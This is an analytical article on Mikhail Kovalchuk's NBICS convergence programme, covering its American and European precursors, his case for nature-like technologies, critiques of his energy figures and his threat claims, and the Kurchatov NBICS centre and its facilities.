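# Mikhail Kovalchuk and NBICS convergence

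## The American NBIC idea and what Kovalchuk changed

NBICS convergence is a Russian programme for merging nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology, cognitive science and the social sciences and humanities into a single field of work. The physicist Mikhail Kovalchuk, who heads the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, has argued for it since about 2006. He took the first four letters from a 2002 American report, whose editors used "NBIC" for a set of technologies that might together enhance human abilities. In Kovalchuk's version, the S covers the social sciences and humanities and any technologies that build on them. Convergence would go further than having a physicist and a linguist cooperate on a project, because it would merge their subjects into one.

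Kovalchuk, born in 1946, studied physics in Leningrad and made his career at the Institute of Crystallography in Moscow, where he used X-rays to study the structure of crystals and thin surface layers. He became its director, and in 1999 he took charge of setting up a synchrotron facility (an accelerator that produces very intense X-rays) at the Kurchatov Institute, the former centre of Soviet nuclear research. He has run the whole Kurchatov Institute since 2005, first as director and since December 2015 as president. From 2001 to 2012 he was also academic secretary of the Russian president's council on science, so he has promoted NBICS from inside the state's science administration as well as from a laboratory. His brother Yury is a banker with close ties to Vladimir Putin. His influence has had limits. In 2007 he became acting vice-president of the Russian Academy of Sciences for nanotechnology,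 a post that the academy's charter reserves for full members, but in 2008 the academy refused him full membership despite pressure from Putin.

### The American report

The National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research, and the US Department of Commerce held a workshop on the four fields in December 2001. Two of the foundation's staff, Roco and Bainbridge, collected the results in the report *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*. It opens with their own overview, followed by statements and "visionary projects" from a long list of contributors that included the former House Speaker Newt Gingrich. The report came out in Arlington, Virginia, in June 2002, but some later writers date it to 2001, the year of the workshop, or to 2003, when the publisher Kluwer brought it out as a book.

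Nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology belong together in this scheme because each is an "enabling" technology, one that serves many industries and has no single product. In *Converging Technologies*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2004) later explained how they help one another. Nanotechnology treats anything made of molecules as one kind of engineering problem, and it gives biologists new probes, sensors and imaging methods. Biotechnology finds processes in living cells that engineers can borrow, such as how cells recognise and move particular molecules. Information technology turns physical states into data, models them, and controls instruments finely enough to work at very small scales. Cognitive science, the fourth member, contributes knowledge of how people perceive, think and communicate. In the American report it also helps define the goal, since the human mind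 is one of the main things the other three are supposed to improve.

The passages that Nordmann reprinted show how far the improvement might go. One predicts fast, direct links between brains and machines that would transform factory work, control cars, "ensure military superiority" and make new sports and art forms possible. Another describes a sixth sense that would let a person "gulp" a book, making its contents immediately available for reasoning. A third says that brain implants and cloning experiments may require wholly new ethical principles. Others were pursuing similar improvements. In March 2002 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened an institute, with 44 professors, to design a battle suit that would protect soldiers and increase their muscular strength, although Nordmann thought this project had perhaps received more attention than it deserved.

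Some early readers feared the report was a plan to turn humans into machines, while others found it too good to be true. In *Информационное общество и НБИКС-революция* (*The Information Society and the NBICS Revolution*), Alekseeva and Arshinov (2016) call it extremely optimistic, though with reservations about ethics and public needs. They also cite critics who dismissed it as propaganda, a dream of curing every ill and guaranteeing economic growth and happiness.

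### The European answer

In response, the European Commission set up a group of 25 experts in December 2003, with Kristine Bruland as chair and Nordmann as rapporteur. They delivered their report in July 2004. Its most useful contribution is probably its definition of converging technologies as technologies and bodies of knowledge that "enable each other in the pursuit of a common goal". This definition leaves the goal open, so the Americans' "improving human performance" becomes only one possible choice. The goals in an earlier Canadian foresight report were health, food systems and ecosystems. A Norwegian researcher proposed waters that are good for salmon as a goal, and included salmon genomics and economics among the converging fields. The experts considered examples of their own, including obesity treatment and natural language processing, but declined to recommend any one agenda. They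 called their approach "Converging Technologies for the European Knowledge Society", a name vague enough to cover many agendas.

They were wary of the American goal in particular. They proposed that research concentrate on engineering *for* the mind and body rather than *of* them. This meant favoring better surroundings for thinking, or devices with which people monitor their own health, over implants. They also asked for a strict line between military ambitions and European work on these technologies.

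If the goal is open, somebody has to choose it, and much of the larger role Nordmann gave to the social sciences and humanities follows from that. He wanted social researchers to work alongside engineers from the start, and philosophy and ethics to help where a new technology disrupts an established way of life. He also listed what these disciplines give engineers directly: game theory for calculating strategies, semiotics as a general theory of signs, and, from the social sciences, methods of statistical inference and some understanding of how inventions spread. A company that ignores how inventions spread may launch a sound product that the public rejects.

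Nordmann also saw a limit to convergence. Engineers who build upwards from molecules assume that their problems have a physical basis. He argued that meaning, social interaction and even cognition may come from socialisation rather than physical facts, in which case work at the molecular level will not reach them.

The experts alone were responsible for all this, and the Commission did not have to agree. Even so, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* of a later EU project on converging technologies and the social sciences, the experts' concept came to be seen as the official European approach and inspired further research, while some Commission officials kept promoting ideas that had little to do with it.

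### Who added the S

Russian writers tend to connect the S in NBICS with Kovalchuk. Korneev (2024), in *Роль гуманитарного знания в становлении конвергентных технологий*, a philosophy thesis on what the humanities contribute to convergent technologies, credits the longer abbreviation to an article that Kovalchuk published in 2011. Korneev adds that something similar had appeared in the 2002 American report but had not caught on. Jim Spohrer of IBM did put "NBICS (Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno-Socio)" in the title of his essay for that report, nine years before Kovalchuk's article. Other contributors also looked beyond the natural sciences, including the sociologist Sherry Turkle and Robert Horn, a researcher on visual language who expected technology to enrich the arts. Korneev nevertheless judges the report's treatment of the humanities superficial, and its editors, Roco and Bainbridge, kept to four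 fields in the title.

In Europe the idea was in print by 2004. The cover of Nordmann's report follows the four American prefixes with "Socio", "Anthro", "Philo", "Geo", "Eco" and several more, which reads partly as a joke about where such lists end. Russian philosophers had also taken up the subject before 2011. Pride and Medvedev (2008), in *Феномен NBIC-конвергенции*, discussed the American idea under its four-letter name. Two years later Arshinov and Gorokhov (2010), in *Социальное измерение NBIC-междисциплинарности*, argued that technology that promises to improve human beings also endangers them, and that social scientists and humanities scholars, as well as natural scientists and engineers, should weigh the benefits against the dangers.

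Kovalchuk seems to have settled on "NBICS" slowly. The faculty he set up at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology in 2009 had four fields in its name. The English abstract of the 2011 article still has "NBIC" and mentions the social sciences and humanities separately, as fields whose role he emphasises. Other people still drop the "S", and Alekseeva and Arshinov observed in 2016 that most discussions leave out the social sciences and humanities. Kovalchuk can fairly claim to have taken a label that had not caught on in the United States and attached it to a large state institute, with a purpose that Spohrer and his colleagues had not had in mind.

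### A different purpose

Kovalchuk stated that purpose in *Convergence of sciences and technologies* (2011), which described a shift from narrow specialisms, and an economy divided into separate branches, towards merged sciences and technologies. The main goal of the merger, he wrote, is to create "anthropomorphic technical systems similar to living natural constructions". He meant machines built on human biological principles, eventually with elements of consciousness and an ability to learn about the world. They would be made using the most advanced technology available and what scientists know about living nature and human beings. He kept the American list of fields but changed the aim from upgrading the human body and mind to using them as the model for a new kind of machine.

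He later made this aim part of a larger environmental one. The fullest English statement is in *Nature-like and Convergent Technologies Driving the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2019), from UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development. The document draws on research papers by Kovalchuk and two Kurchatov colleagues. It grew out of a 2018 forum in Sochi that UNIDO organised with the Kurchatov Institute and a Russian ministry, and that the Russian government paid for. It is therefore not an outside assessment, even though it came from a UN agency.

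Two terms from it recur throughout Kovalchuk's work. The technosphere is everything people have built, viewed as a single system in contrast to the biosphere, the system of living things. He argues that the technosphere has grown at the biosphere's expense over the past 300 years. His remedy is nature-like technology, which reproduces the processes of living nature and fits into its cycles of energy and matter instead of draining them. NBICS convergence is how he proposes to make such technology, and the anthropomorphic machines of the 2011 article reappear as a more advanced stage of the same work.

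Kovalchuk's version is by far the most ambitious of the three. The Americans chose four fields and wanted to make people more capable. The Europeans left both the fields and the goal open, and accepted projects as small as a better way to treat obesity. Kovalchuk fixes the number of fields at five and wants them to provide a new technological base for civilisation. Such a broad goal is hard to test, because almost any modern invention could count as a step towards it. Korneev, for instance, says that the American report led to many convergence projects, and lists 3D printers, blockchain, driverless vehicles and genome sequencing among those already in commercial production. Both 3D printers and genome sequencing existed well before the 2001 workshop, so at least those two did not originate with it.

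Some critics go further and argue that "NBIC convergence" is only a political construct, with no definite counterpart in what scientists do. Alekseeva and Arshinov reply that people also accused the early enthusiasts of cybernetics and the information society of propaganda and exaggeration. The accusations had good grounds and many of the forecasts failed, but the computer revolution still happened. This shows that a real change can be accompanied by hype. It gives no particular reason to think that NBICS is such a case, since many hyped programmes have led nowhere. The two philosophers are also defending something weaker than Kovalchuk's merger. In their view, developments in one field can prompt questions and methods in another while the sciences remain independent and not fully integrated.

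### What the humanities are supposed to do

Korneev's complaint is more specific. Kovalchuk explains the S by saying that researchers will inevitably have to turn to the humanities, but he does not examine in any detail how disciplines as different as engineering and the humanities would interact. Korneev thinks the problem is general, and that scholars in the humanities mostly interpret convergent technologies after the fact, describing events and tracing trends, with no part in setting the goals. He wrote the thesis under Alekseeva's supervision at the Institute of Philosophy in Moscow, so he is outside the Kurchatov Institute but within the small Russian circle that takes NBICS seriously.

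The material that Kovalchuk's team supplied to UNIDO gives a partial answer, using research on cognition as an example. Linguists, psychologists and sociologists used to do this research with the methods of their own disciplines. Now, the team argues, the main tools are brain scanners and other physical instruments, and researchers state their results in the terms of physics, mathematics and computer science. This at least describes a mechanism, in which the questions come from the human sciences, the instruments and vocabulary come from the natural sciences, and the result is a single field.

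The merger is lopsided, however. Nothing in the example requires a physicist to change a method or a goal because of something a linguist knows, and it gives no guidance on what a historian or a lawyer would contribute. In the Kurchatov Institute's work on cultural heritage, too, natural scientists apply their methods to historical objects. The example also assumes that physical methods can capture meaning and social behaviour, which Nordmann had doubted. If he was right, a brain scan of someone reading a sentence will leave out much of what the linguist wanted to know.

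A second possible role for the S is more distant. Once engineers can build anthropomorphic machines, Kovalchuk's team expects them to build whole communities of such machines, which would interact with one another and with people and have social functions. Designing a community presumably takes some knowledge of how communities work, so social scientists would take part in the engineering itself. The team does not say what they would do, and the role depends on machines that, in the team's sequence, come only after nature-like systems.

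## Kovalchuk's argument for convergence, step by step

Kovalchuk set out his case most fully in *Naturelike Technologies* (Kovalchuk, Naraikin and Yatsishina, 2019), an article with two Kurchatov colleagues, and UNIDO's report of the same year repeats much of it. The article begins with the Second World War. Kovalchuk and his colleagues write that the Soviet Union had the strongest army in the world by the spring of 1945, but that the American atomic bombs put that strength in doubt in August. The country kept its position, they argue, because it had started its own atomic project in the autumn of 1942, when the war was going badly. They conclude that a state must prepare for the next decisive technology even while it struggles with immediate needs. They think nature-like technology is the next one.

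Their case for it has six steps:

1. Industry has broken the closed cycle in which nature reuses its resources.
2. Specialised sciences caused this, because they produced technologies that copy only fragments of nature.
3. Nanotechnology and information technology can reunite the fragments, since they treat living and non-living matter alike.
4. Each of the five NBICS fields supplies a different part of the new technology.
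5. The work leads to anthropomorphic machines, and then to communities of them.
6. People must change their own consciousness to use all this sensibly.

### The broken cycle

The authors argue that the post-war system of ever-growing production worked well enough while it served only the "golden billion", a Russian phrase for the population of the rich countries. As more countries industrialised, humanity came close to exhausting its resources, and the struggle over what remains now dominates world politics. Superior technology is the main weapon in that struggle, and even developed countries could lose their independence to whoever has it. Nature has run on a closed cycle for millions of years without a shortage of energy.

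Hardly anyone disputes that industry depletes resources and damages the biosphere. The argument's picture of nature is more doubtful. Living things have also caused crises. When early microbes began releasing oxygen more than two billion years ago, they probably poisoned much of the life around them. Nature isn't always efficient, either. UNIDO praises it for using each quantum of sunlight with high efficiency, which is roughly true of the first stage of photosynthesis. But a typical crop stores only about 1% of the sunlight's energy, while an ordinary solar panel turns about 20% into electricity. The leaf's advantage over the panel is that it builds and repairs itself from air, water and a few minerals. So the first step supports copying nature in some respects, but engineers would still have to work out which.

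### Two energy figures

To show how wasteful the technosphere is, Kovalchuk and colleagues say that processing one simple voice request from a smartphone takes about 0.1 kWh, enough to boil a litre of water. The comparison with boiling water is correct, since heating a litre from 20°C to 100°C takes about 335 kilojoules, or 0.093 kWh.

Kovalchuk's figure of 100 watt-hours for a "simple" voice request is unsourced and far too high. It is about 400 times the 0.24 watt-hours that Google measured for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant, published in August 2025, which includes idle machines and cooling. Google's number leaves out the phone and the mobile network, but they cannot account for the difference, since a phone's whole battery holds only about 15 watt-hours. Older technology does not explain it either, because Google gave a figure of about 0.3 watt-hours for a web search in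 2009. Some AI requests do use much more. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a ChatGPT query with a very long document attached might take 40 watt-hours, but that is still less than half of Kovalchuk's figure.

The other figure is a forecast that networked information technology will use over 30% of the world's electricity production by 2025, for which the authors cite *More Data, Less Energy*, a 2014 report by the International Energy Agency. They include user devices, network equipment and data centres, but not industrial computing. The agency's headline forecast was much lower, at about 1,140 terawatt-hours a year for network-enabled devices by 2025, or some 6% of the electricity the world was consuming when the report came out. Most of the report is about devices that waste power on standby.

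Kovalchuk's category is wider than the agency's, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. But 30% of world production in 2025 would have been more than 9,000 terawatt-hours, close to everything China generates. Data centres and communication networks would have had to use about 8,000 of those, but the agency estimated that data centres worldwide used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of global consumption. A 2024 study by Jens Malmodin and colleagues at the telecoms companies Ericsson and Telia covered the category closest to Kovalchuk's. They counted user devices, networks and data centres together, and found that these used about 4% of the world's electricity in 2020. Data centres have grown quickly since then, but not nearly enough to bring the total to 30%.

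UNIDO repeated both figures but changed the voice request to a "voice message". It made a more serious change to what a third figure measures. The Russian article says the *efficiency* of energy generation has risen more than three million times over the history of physics, while UNIDO's version says generation itself grew that much. Neither can be literally true. The figure probably refers to energy per kilogram of fuel, since uranium-235 releases roughly three million times as much as coal.

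These mistakes don't refute the first step, because industry could be unsustainable even if voice requests used no energy. They do weaken the case for urgency. The authors used the 30% forecast to predict that energy would seriously limit the digital economy in the near future, and concluded that only revolutionary changes in how people consume energy would be enough. Demand for computing did grow enormously, but ordinary improvements to chips and data centres offset much of the effect on energy use.

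### From fragments to one science

Kovalchuk blames the broken cycle on the way people came to study the world. Natural philosophers treated it as a whole, but as knowledge accumulated, scholars divided it into physics, chemistry and biology, and on the human side into psychology, history and linguistics, each small enough to analyse. Industry then organised itself along similar lines. UNIDO describes the result as "segmented" technology, in which engineers isolate one natural process, reproduce the parts that yield a product and ignore the rest. Kovalchuk and Naraikin were blunter in an earlier article, calling existing technologies bad copies of separate elements of natural processes, according to a notice from the article's publisher, the Moscow security think tank PIR Center (*Mikhail Kovalchuk and Oleg Naraykin on the potential and threats*, 2017).

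This explanation assumes that narrow knowledge caused the damage, but the authors do not defend that premise. A factory owner who pours waste into a river often knows what it will do to the fish, and does it because it is cheap. If prices and weak laws are the main cause, a merged science could produce just as much waste. Specialists have also solved at least one problem of this kind without merging the sciences. The ozone layer is a clear counterexample to UNIDO's claim that technological solutions to global ecological problems have only local effects. Atmospheric chemists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone, governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and industrial chemists supplied substitutes. The layer is slowly recovering.

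The authors say that the sciences began to come together again in the late nineteenth century with "linking" sciences such as biochemistry and geochemistry. They say that two recent technologies take this further, with nanotechnology connecting living and non-living matter at the level of atoms and information technology connecting them at the level of information, since the same methods work for a genome and a bank account.

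That much is right, but it only shows that the fields can share tools. Biochemistry did not absorb biology or chemistry, and universities now teach all three. The rise of linking sciences could therefore equally be evidence that disciplines keep multiplying. To argue from shared tools to a single science, Kovalchuk would need to show that the fields' remaining differences in questions and standards of evidence do not matter much.

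Each of the five fields in NBICS has its own role. Nanotechnology provides new materials with chosen properties. The paper's example is 3D printing, which "grows" an object instead of cutting it from a block and throwing away the rest. Nanotechnology and biotechnology together can reproduce living matter and make hybrids of living and non-living material. Information technology lets artificial objects process information as natural ones do. Cognitive science is needed for machines that can learn about the world, and the social sciences and humanities for machines that have to operate among people. The programme needs all five only if it aims for the last two stages, since the first three fields would be enough for someone who just wanted cleaner factories.

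### A pacemaker that runs on food

The biofuel cell is one of the main results that Kovalchuk and colleagues claim for the Kurchatov Institute, and it shows how the steps are supposed to work in practice. A biofuel cell generates electricity using the chemistry by which living things get energy from food. Enzymes or bacteria on one electrode break down a fuel such as glucose and release electrons. These flow through a circuit to a second electrode, where they usually combine with oxygen and hydrogen ions to make water. Some of the research behind the Kurchatov device used *Gluconobacter oxydans*, a bacterium that oxidises alcohol, on electrodes containing carbon nanomaterials. Kovalchuk and colleagues say they have built and tested a prototype, and that such cells could power medical implants, tiny sensors and robots.

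Kovalchuk explained the idea more simply to the Russian state news service Vesti in November 2026. He said that the brain runs on what a person eats and that a pacemaker could too, without a battery. He called the pacemaker the first simple application, but he still described biofuel cells as something his institute was working on, seven years after the article reported a prototype.

Such a pacemaker fits the early steps quite well. It would run on sugar and oxygen that the body already circulates, instead of a manufactured battery that surgeons must eventually change. Nanotechnology supplies the electrode, biotechnology the enzymes or microbes, and electronics the control of the current. But cognitive science and the humanities have no obvious part in it. The fuel cell is also a "segmented" technology by UNIDO's definition, because its designers take one reaction out of the metabolism and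 leave out the rest. The idea is also much older than NBICS. The British botanist Michael Potter generated electricity from microbes in 1911, and in 2010 a group in Grenoble ran a glucose fuel cell inside living rats.

Some of Kovalchuk's other examples in the interview fit his theory better. Turning farm waste into glucose, and the glucose into lactic and succinic acid for the chemical industry, would close a cycle of materials as he recommends. But he named thermonuclear fusion as the key nature-like technology, and he defines such technology as reproducing the processes of *living* nature. Fusion imitates the Sun, which is not alive, so it falls outside that definition. A broader definition that included copying any natural process might also include burning coal.

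### Humanlike machines and changed people

The fifth step departs from the argument's environmental starting point. Kovalchuk and colleagues present the move from nature-like systems to anthropomorphic machines, and then to communities of them, as the natural direction of the work. But a shortage of resources gives nobody a reason to build a conscious machine, since water filters and biofuel cells can work without being conscious.

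The missing step is probably about energy. The human brain uses very little power for what it does, so engineers who want energy-efficient computers have good reason to study it. Even then, they would be copying how the brain saves energy, and it is a further assumption that doing so would also produce consciousness or that consciousness would be worth having.

In the sixth step, the authors write that humanity needs a "radical transformation" of its consciousness to use convergent technologies wisely. UNIDO agrees that without such a change the prospects could be empty. Better technology is plausibly not enough by itself, since people may use efficient machines to consume more. But this weakens the case for the programme. If attitudes to consumption have to change anyway, it is unclear how much of the problem that change would solve with existing technology.

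Neither text explains who would change people's consciousness, or how. UNIDO comes closest, in an unsettling passage which says that the human being "sooner or later, becomes the object of scientific and technological influence", and that this is why the S in NBICS is essential. This may only mean that technology will affect people and that someone should study the effects. But given the demand for a radical transformation, it could also mean that social science will help bring that transformation about. Kovalchuk lists something very similar among the dangers of his programme.

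### The dangers

Kovalchuk and colleagues think that anyone who can reproduce the processes of life can also interfere with them, including with human evolution, and they regard this as the gravest risk. They describe two types of interference, biological and cognitive. The biological type uses artificial cells and organisms, which could become extremely effective medicines or weapons of mass destruction. The cognitive type acts on the mind, for example through brain-machine interfaces that give someone a false picture of reality, or combined human-machine systems that another person controls from outside. They say the internet already allows fairly effective control of individual and mass consciousness by combining three of the five NBICS fields: information technology, cognitive science, and the social sciences and humanities. They also want the social sciences and humanities to help transform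 human consciousness for the better, but they do not say how to tell the good use from the bad.

They think three features make the risks worse. Civilian and military uses are hard to separate, so existing controls do not work well. The technologies are fairly cheap, and a weapon might be made without a large factory and delivered without an expensive missile. Nobody can foresee everything an artificial organism will do once it escapes. These concerns are serious, and many biosecurity specialists outside Russia share them.

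The authors go well beyond that consensus when they claim that a biological weapon could select its victims by ethnic group. A geneticist with posts in Moscow and at Rutgers University told The Moscow Times (2017) that an ethnic weapon would be "impossible". It would need a genetic marker that everyone in the target group has and nobody else does, and the mixed populations of large modern countries have no such markers. He was responding to a different scare, but his objection applies here too.

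As a remedy, Kovalchuk and Naraikin want states to control these technologies while scientists are still developing them. In the PIR Center notice, they say that earlier treaties on nuclear, chemical and bacteriological weapons controlled the results of technology, and that waiting for results may be too late with convergent technologies. Kovalchuk called for an international safety mechanism in a December 2015 lecture, according to St. Petersburg Polytechnic University (2015). He again asked for international norms at an industrial summit in July 2019, according to Invest in Regions' *Nature-Like Technologies* (2019).

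The contrast with earlier treaties is too sharp, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids states to develop such weapons, though it has no inspection system. The low cost that worries Kovalchuk would also make inspection harder. Inspectors can watch uranium enrichment partly because it takes large, conspicuous plants, whereas a small biology laboratory looks much like any other. His proposal makes sense as a goal, but it does not yet include a method for achieving it.

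### The 2015 speech

For a detailed analysis of the threats, the 2019 article refers to a speech Kovalchuk gave on 30 September 2015 to the Federation Council, the upper house of the Russian parliament. Two days earlier, Putin had recommended nature-like technologies to the UN General Assembly. *Official people of Mikhail Kovalchuk* (2016), a Radio Liberty report carried by the Russian science site Vechnaya Molodost, quotes Kovalchuk as saying that science can now intervene in human evolution, and that the goal is to create a new subspecies of *Homo sapiens*, the "service person". These people would have limited self-awareness, their reproduction would be controlled, and they would live on cheap genetically modified food. Kovalchuk said that this was already happening and that nobody could prevent it.

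He did not say directly who was doing it. But he quoted a 1974 American national security memorandum on population policy, and said that the titles of projects at DARPA, the US military's research agency, were enough to show the scale of the work on mind control and "ethnogenetic systems". East-West Digital News' *Rosneft and Putin’s alleged daughter lead search for ‘Russian gene’* also took him to mean the United States. He said the methods for producing service people included an absolute view of individual freedom, childless families and the acceptance of gay and transgender people. None of this is evidence of a programme to breed servants. The memorandum was about birth rates in poorer countries, and project titles reveal little about what the projects achieved.

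In the speech, Kovalchuk was clearer about what he wanted from the state. He recalled the nuclear rivalry with the United States, warned against letting one country own a decisive technology, and asked for convergent research to become a strategic priority in Russia. The reasoning is the same as in the 1945 story that opens the later article. It is hard to reconcile with his appeals for international control, since a country that believes its rival is breeding a servant race has little reason to slow down or open its laboratories.

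### Convergence as a metaphor

In January 2016 the president of the Russian Academy of Sciences circulated a draft strategy for convergent technologies that named Kovalchuk as the source of its key ideas. Vechnaya Molodost reports that the strategy would have moved 5–10% of the state's spending on civilian science to the new priority, and that it gave no concrete example of a result that convergence should produce. Scientists expected a presidential council to discuss the draft that month, but it was not on the agenda, reportedly because several branches of the academy had reviewed it unfavourably. The physicist Mikhail Feigelman thought the whole idea was an attempt to sell thin air to people who do not understand how science works. He said that new things sometimes appear where two sciences meet, but that forcing sciences together produces nothing viable.

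Danilin (2017), who studies innovation policy at a Moscow institute of the academy, makes a calmer version of this criticism in *Convergent (NBIC) Technologies*. He argues that NBIC never became a concept that policymakers could fully put into practice, and was "mostly a metaphor" for disciplines working together more. He thinks it could still have been useful as a reason to train people differently and reform the way countries organise research. But political elites liked it because a revolutionary technology seemed to offer a way to avoid difficult reforms. His article is about the concept worldwide, especially its appeal to emerging economies, but the warning also fits Russia, where one institute was asking for a large share of the science budget.

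The best reply to the critics starts from a point they accept. Alexei Grinbaum, a philosopher of science at France's atomic energy commission who took part in the European discussions of the early 2000s, told Radio Liberty that there are hundreds of examples of convergence. A robot that interacts with people, for example, needs results from computing, cognitive science and other fields. Grinbaum also found some active areas of research in the draft strategy, such as synthetic biology and systems that join living and inanimate parts. A defender of Kovalchuk could add that someone has to organise this kind of work. If specialists need the same X-ray source and students who can talk to both physicists and biologists, somebody has to pay for these things, and a metaphor is useful if it persuades a government to do so.

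This defends a programme of shared laboratories and broader training, which is roughly what Danilin thought the concept was good for, but it does not defend the merger. Grinbaum argued that convergence happens around a particular product, while the contributing disciplines keep their identities. He dismissed the idea that all sciences will fuse into one as political rhetoric. To answer him, Kovalchuk would need a result that a team of separate specialists could not have reached. The achievements in the 2019 article include burn dressings, artificial skin and scans of Egyptian mummies, but the authors do not argue that any of them is such a result. The mummy project, which they offer as a vivid example of the humanities merging with natural science, had a team of physicists, historians, archaeologists, anthropologists, forensic experts and doctors.

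## The Kurchatov NBICS centre and the MIPT faculty

Kovalchuk has tried to put his theory into practice at the Kurchatov NBICS centre in Moscow. He wants its work to run in stages, each building on the last. Physicists find out how atoms fit together in a natural object. Other laboratories use that knowledge to make hybrids of living and non-living material, and artificial versions of biological materials such as skin. Engineers then turn the materials into devices. According to Kovalchuk and colleagues, the last stage is to build machines that imitate living things and eventually people.

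The first link depends on large machines. In a synchrotron, electrons circle at almost the speed of light and give off intense X-rays when magnets bend their path. The X-rays scatter off the electrons in a sample, and the resulting pattern shows where its atoms are. A reactor supplies neutrons, which scatter off atomic nuclei and can locate light atoms, such as hydrogen, that are hard to detect with X-rays. To design a drug, for instance, biologists can grow crystals of a protein involved in a disease, physicists can work out its structure at the synchrotron, and chemists can look for a molecule that fits it.

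Kovalchuk gave another example in a 2013 lecture, published that year in *К 70-летию Национального исследовательского центра «Курчатовский институт»*, a special issue of the Russian science magazine Природа for the institute's 70th anniversary. Nanotechnology supplies a semiconductor, and biotechnology adds a detector made of organic molecules. Information technology lets the device process what it measures, and cognitive science provides algorithms for "animating" the system. The first three steps describe a biosensor, a type of device that people with diabetes have used for decades to measure their glucose. Only the fourth step is new, and Kovalchuk did not explain what it would add.

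Kovalchuk and colleagues write that their machines can show the atomic structure of living matter but are too slow to show atoms moving. To copy a natural process, they need to see it happen. They call the future study of this motion "4D crystallography", with time as the fourth dimension, and it is their main scientific reason for wanting new machines.

### What the centre contains

Kovalchuk and colleagues list the centre's main parts as follows:

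- a synchrotron X-ray source;
- neutron sources, including the PIK reactor near St Petersburg;
- a supercomputer centre;
- a complex of "biological models", which probably means laboratory animals;
- a unit for protein crystallography;
- a unit for genomics, bioinformatics and synthetic biology;
- a unit for hybrid materials and microscopic electromechanical devices;
- a unit for nuclear medicine and radiotherapy;
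- a unit for neurocognitive technologies, the social sciences and the humanities;
- units for superconductors and for new energy technologies.

They introduce these eleven items as examples of "more than 45" megascience facilities. A megascience facility is normally one very large shared machine, such as a synchrotron, but several items on the list are instead groups of laboratories, and one is a humanities unit. PIK was still unfinished at the time. In the 2013 lecture, Kovalchuk named only three large facilities as the core of the centre: the synchrotron, the IR-8 research reactor and the supercomputer.

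The number 45 probably includes individual instruments or laboratories, though the authors do not say how they counted. In the usual sense of the word, 45 is not believable, because the world has only about 70 synchrotron sources, according to the Russian government's programme for synchrotron and neutron research (2020, amended 2025).

It is also hard to tell which work belongs to the centre and which to the rest of the Kurchatov Institute. A diagram in Kovalchuk and Naraikin's undated slides *От атомного проекта к «конвергенции»* places isotopes, hydrogen power and thermonuclear fusion around the NBICS centre, but the institute worked on isotopes and fusion long before anyone there spoke of convergence. Counting this older work as the centre's own would overstate its achievements.

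The unit for the social sciences and humanities, the S in NBICS, works on only a narrow part of those fields. In 2013 it mainly studied how people communicate and make decisions, to help engineers design interfaces between people and machines. A separate group studied the history and philosophy of convergence using the institute's own experience, so it was partly writing about the programme that employed it.

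Having everything on one site does help with some questions, though the two examples here support sharing equipment rather than merging the sciences. Kovalchuk's best example is the effect of low doses of radiation on astronauts during long flights. The Kurchatov Institute has sources of many kinds of radiation, and the centre has biologists who can test the effects on stem cells, genes, the immune system and cognition. The centre has also helped archaeologists who wanted to know what was inside medieval crosses from the Suzdal region. Neutron imaging let the team examine the contents without opening the crosses.

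### When it began and who paid

The centre probably dates from 2009, although it took several more years to complete. St. Petersburg Polytechnic University and Scientific Russia's *NRC Kurchatov Institute* both give that year, but their wording is so similar that they may have used the same official biography. Better evidence is a June 2009 news item from Eternal Youth (Vechnaya Molodost), *Nanobioinfocognotechnologists will be taught in the Chicken Coop*, which reported that students would train at the Kurchatov Institute's centre for nano-, bio-, info- and cogno-technologies. The centre therefore already existed, at least as an organisation, with four fields in its name.

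In June 2012 the council of the International Association of Academies of Sciences (2012), which brings together academies mainly from former Soviet countries, noted in a resolution that the centre's formation was "being completed". This is consistent with an earlier opening date, since a new centre can open before all its units are ready. By then the centre's name included the social sciences and humanities, the S in NBICS. Kovalchuk said in 2013 that the S was the logical result of the centre's first stage of development.

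Some of the equipment was much older. Soviet planners approved the synchrotron in 1978, and Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, opened it in October 1999, according to the Kurchatov Institute's *History*. The institute modernised it between 2007 and 2009. Kovalchuk therefore built the centre partly by adding new laboratories to machines he already ran.

The money for expansion came with a national push for nanotechnology. In April 2007 Putin held a meeting at the Kurchatov Institute and launched a strategy to develop the industry. Kovalchuk and colleagues say that the strategy's first two stages, from 2007 to 2015, provided the staff, equipment and ideas on which the centre is based, but they do not give the centre's cost. The institute also became the lead scientific organisation for a federal programme on nanotechnology infrastructure, for which the government planned funding of nearly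 28 billion roubles in 2008–2010. That money was for laboratories across the country, so it is only an upper limit on what the centre could have received from the programme.

A second decision gave Kovalchuk more sites. *Kurchatov Synchrotron Radiation Source Facilities Modernization* (Blokhov, Leonov and colleagues, 2010) states that a presidential order of 30 September 2009 created a national research centre around the Kurchatov Institute. The centre joined the institute to three other physics laboratories. *Russia restructures physics labs* (Guinnessy, 2009) reported that the laboratories cautiously welcomed the attention, but that Kurchatov researchers were "up in arms" about a separate plan to split basic from applied research. Two of the added laboratories, at Gatchina and Protvino, are now the sites of the institute's two flagship projects.

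### PIK and the planned synchrotrons

PIK, a reactor at Gatchina, produces neutrons for research. Soviet engineers began building it in the 1970s. Kovalchuk said in 2013 that it had passed its first low-power test and needed a few more years before it could generate real power. Around 2016 he said it was about to start. In 2019 he and his colleagues wrote that construction was nearly finished. The version of the government programme in force in April 2026 describes the reactor as built, with operators still raising its power towards the planned 100 megawatts. The plan calls for 25 experimental stations there in 2026.

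Kovalchuk and colleagues called PIK the world's most powerful neutron source. In an August 2026 interview with the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026), *Михаил Ковальчук: между мозгом и искусственным интеллектом есть связь*, he called it "one of the most powerful". This more careful description is better because experimenters care about the number of neutrons reaching their samples, which does not depend on a reactor's heat output alone. The government's target for PIK is 1.2 quadrillion neutrons per square centimetre per second, while the research reactor at Grenoble in France reaches about 1.5 quadrillion with little more than half the power.

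The programme classes the synchrotron now running in Moscow as "generation 2+". Later generations produce brighter and more sharply focused X-rays, and several countries have used third-generation machines since the 1990s. Russian scientists also relied on shared European machines in Grenoble and Hamburg, but Western partners cut back this cooperation after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The new domestic machines therefore matter more than when the government first planned them.

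| Machine | Location | Plan | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
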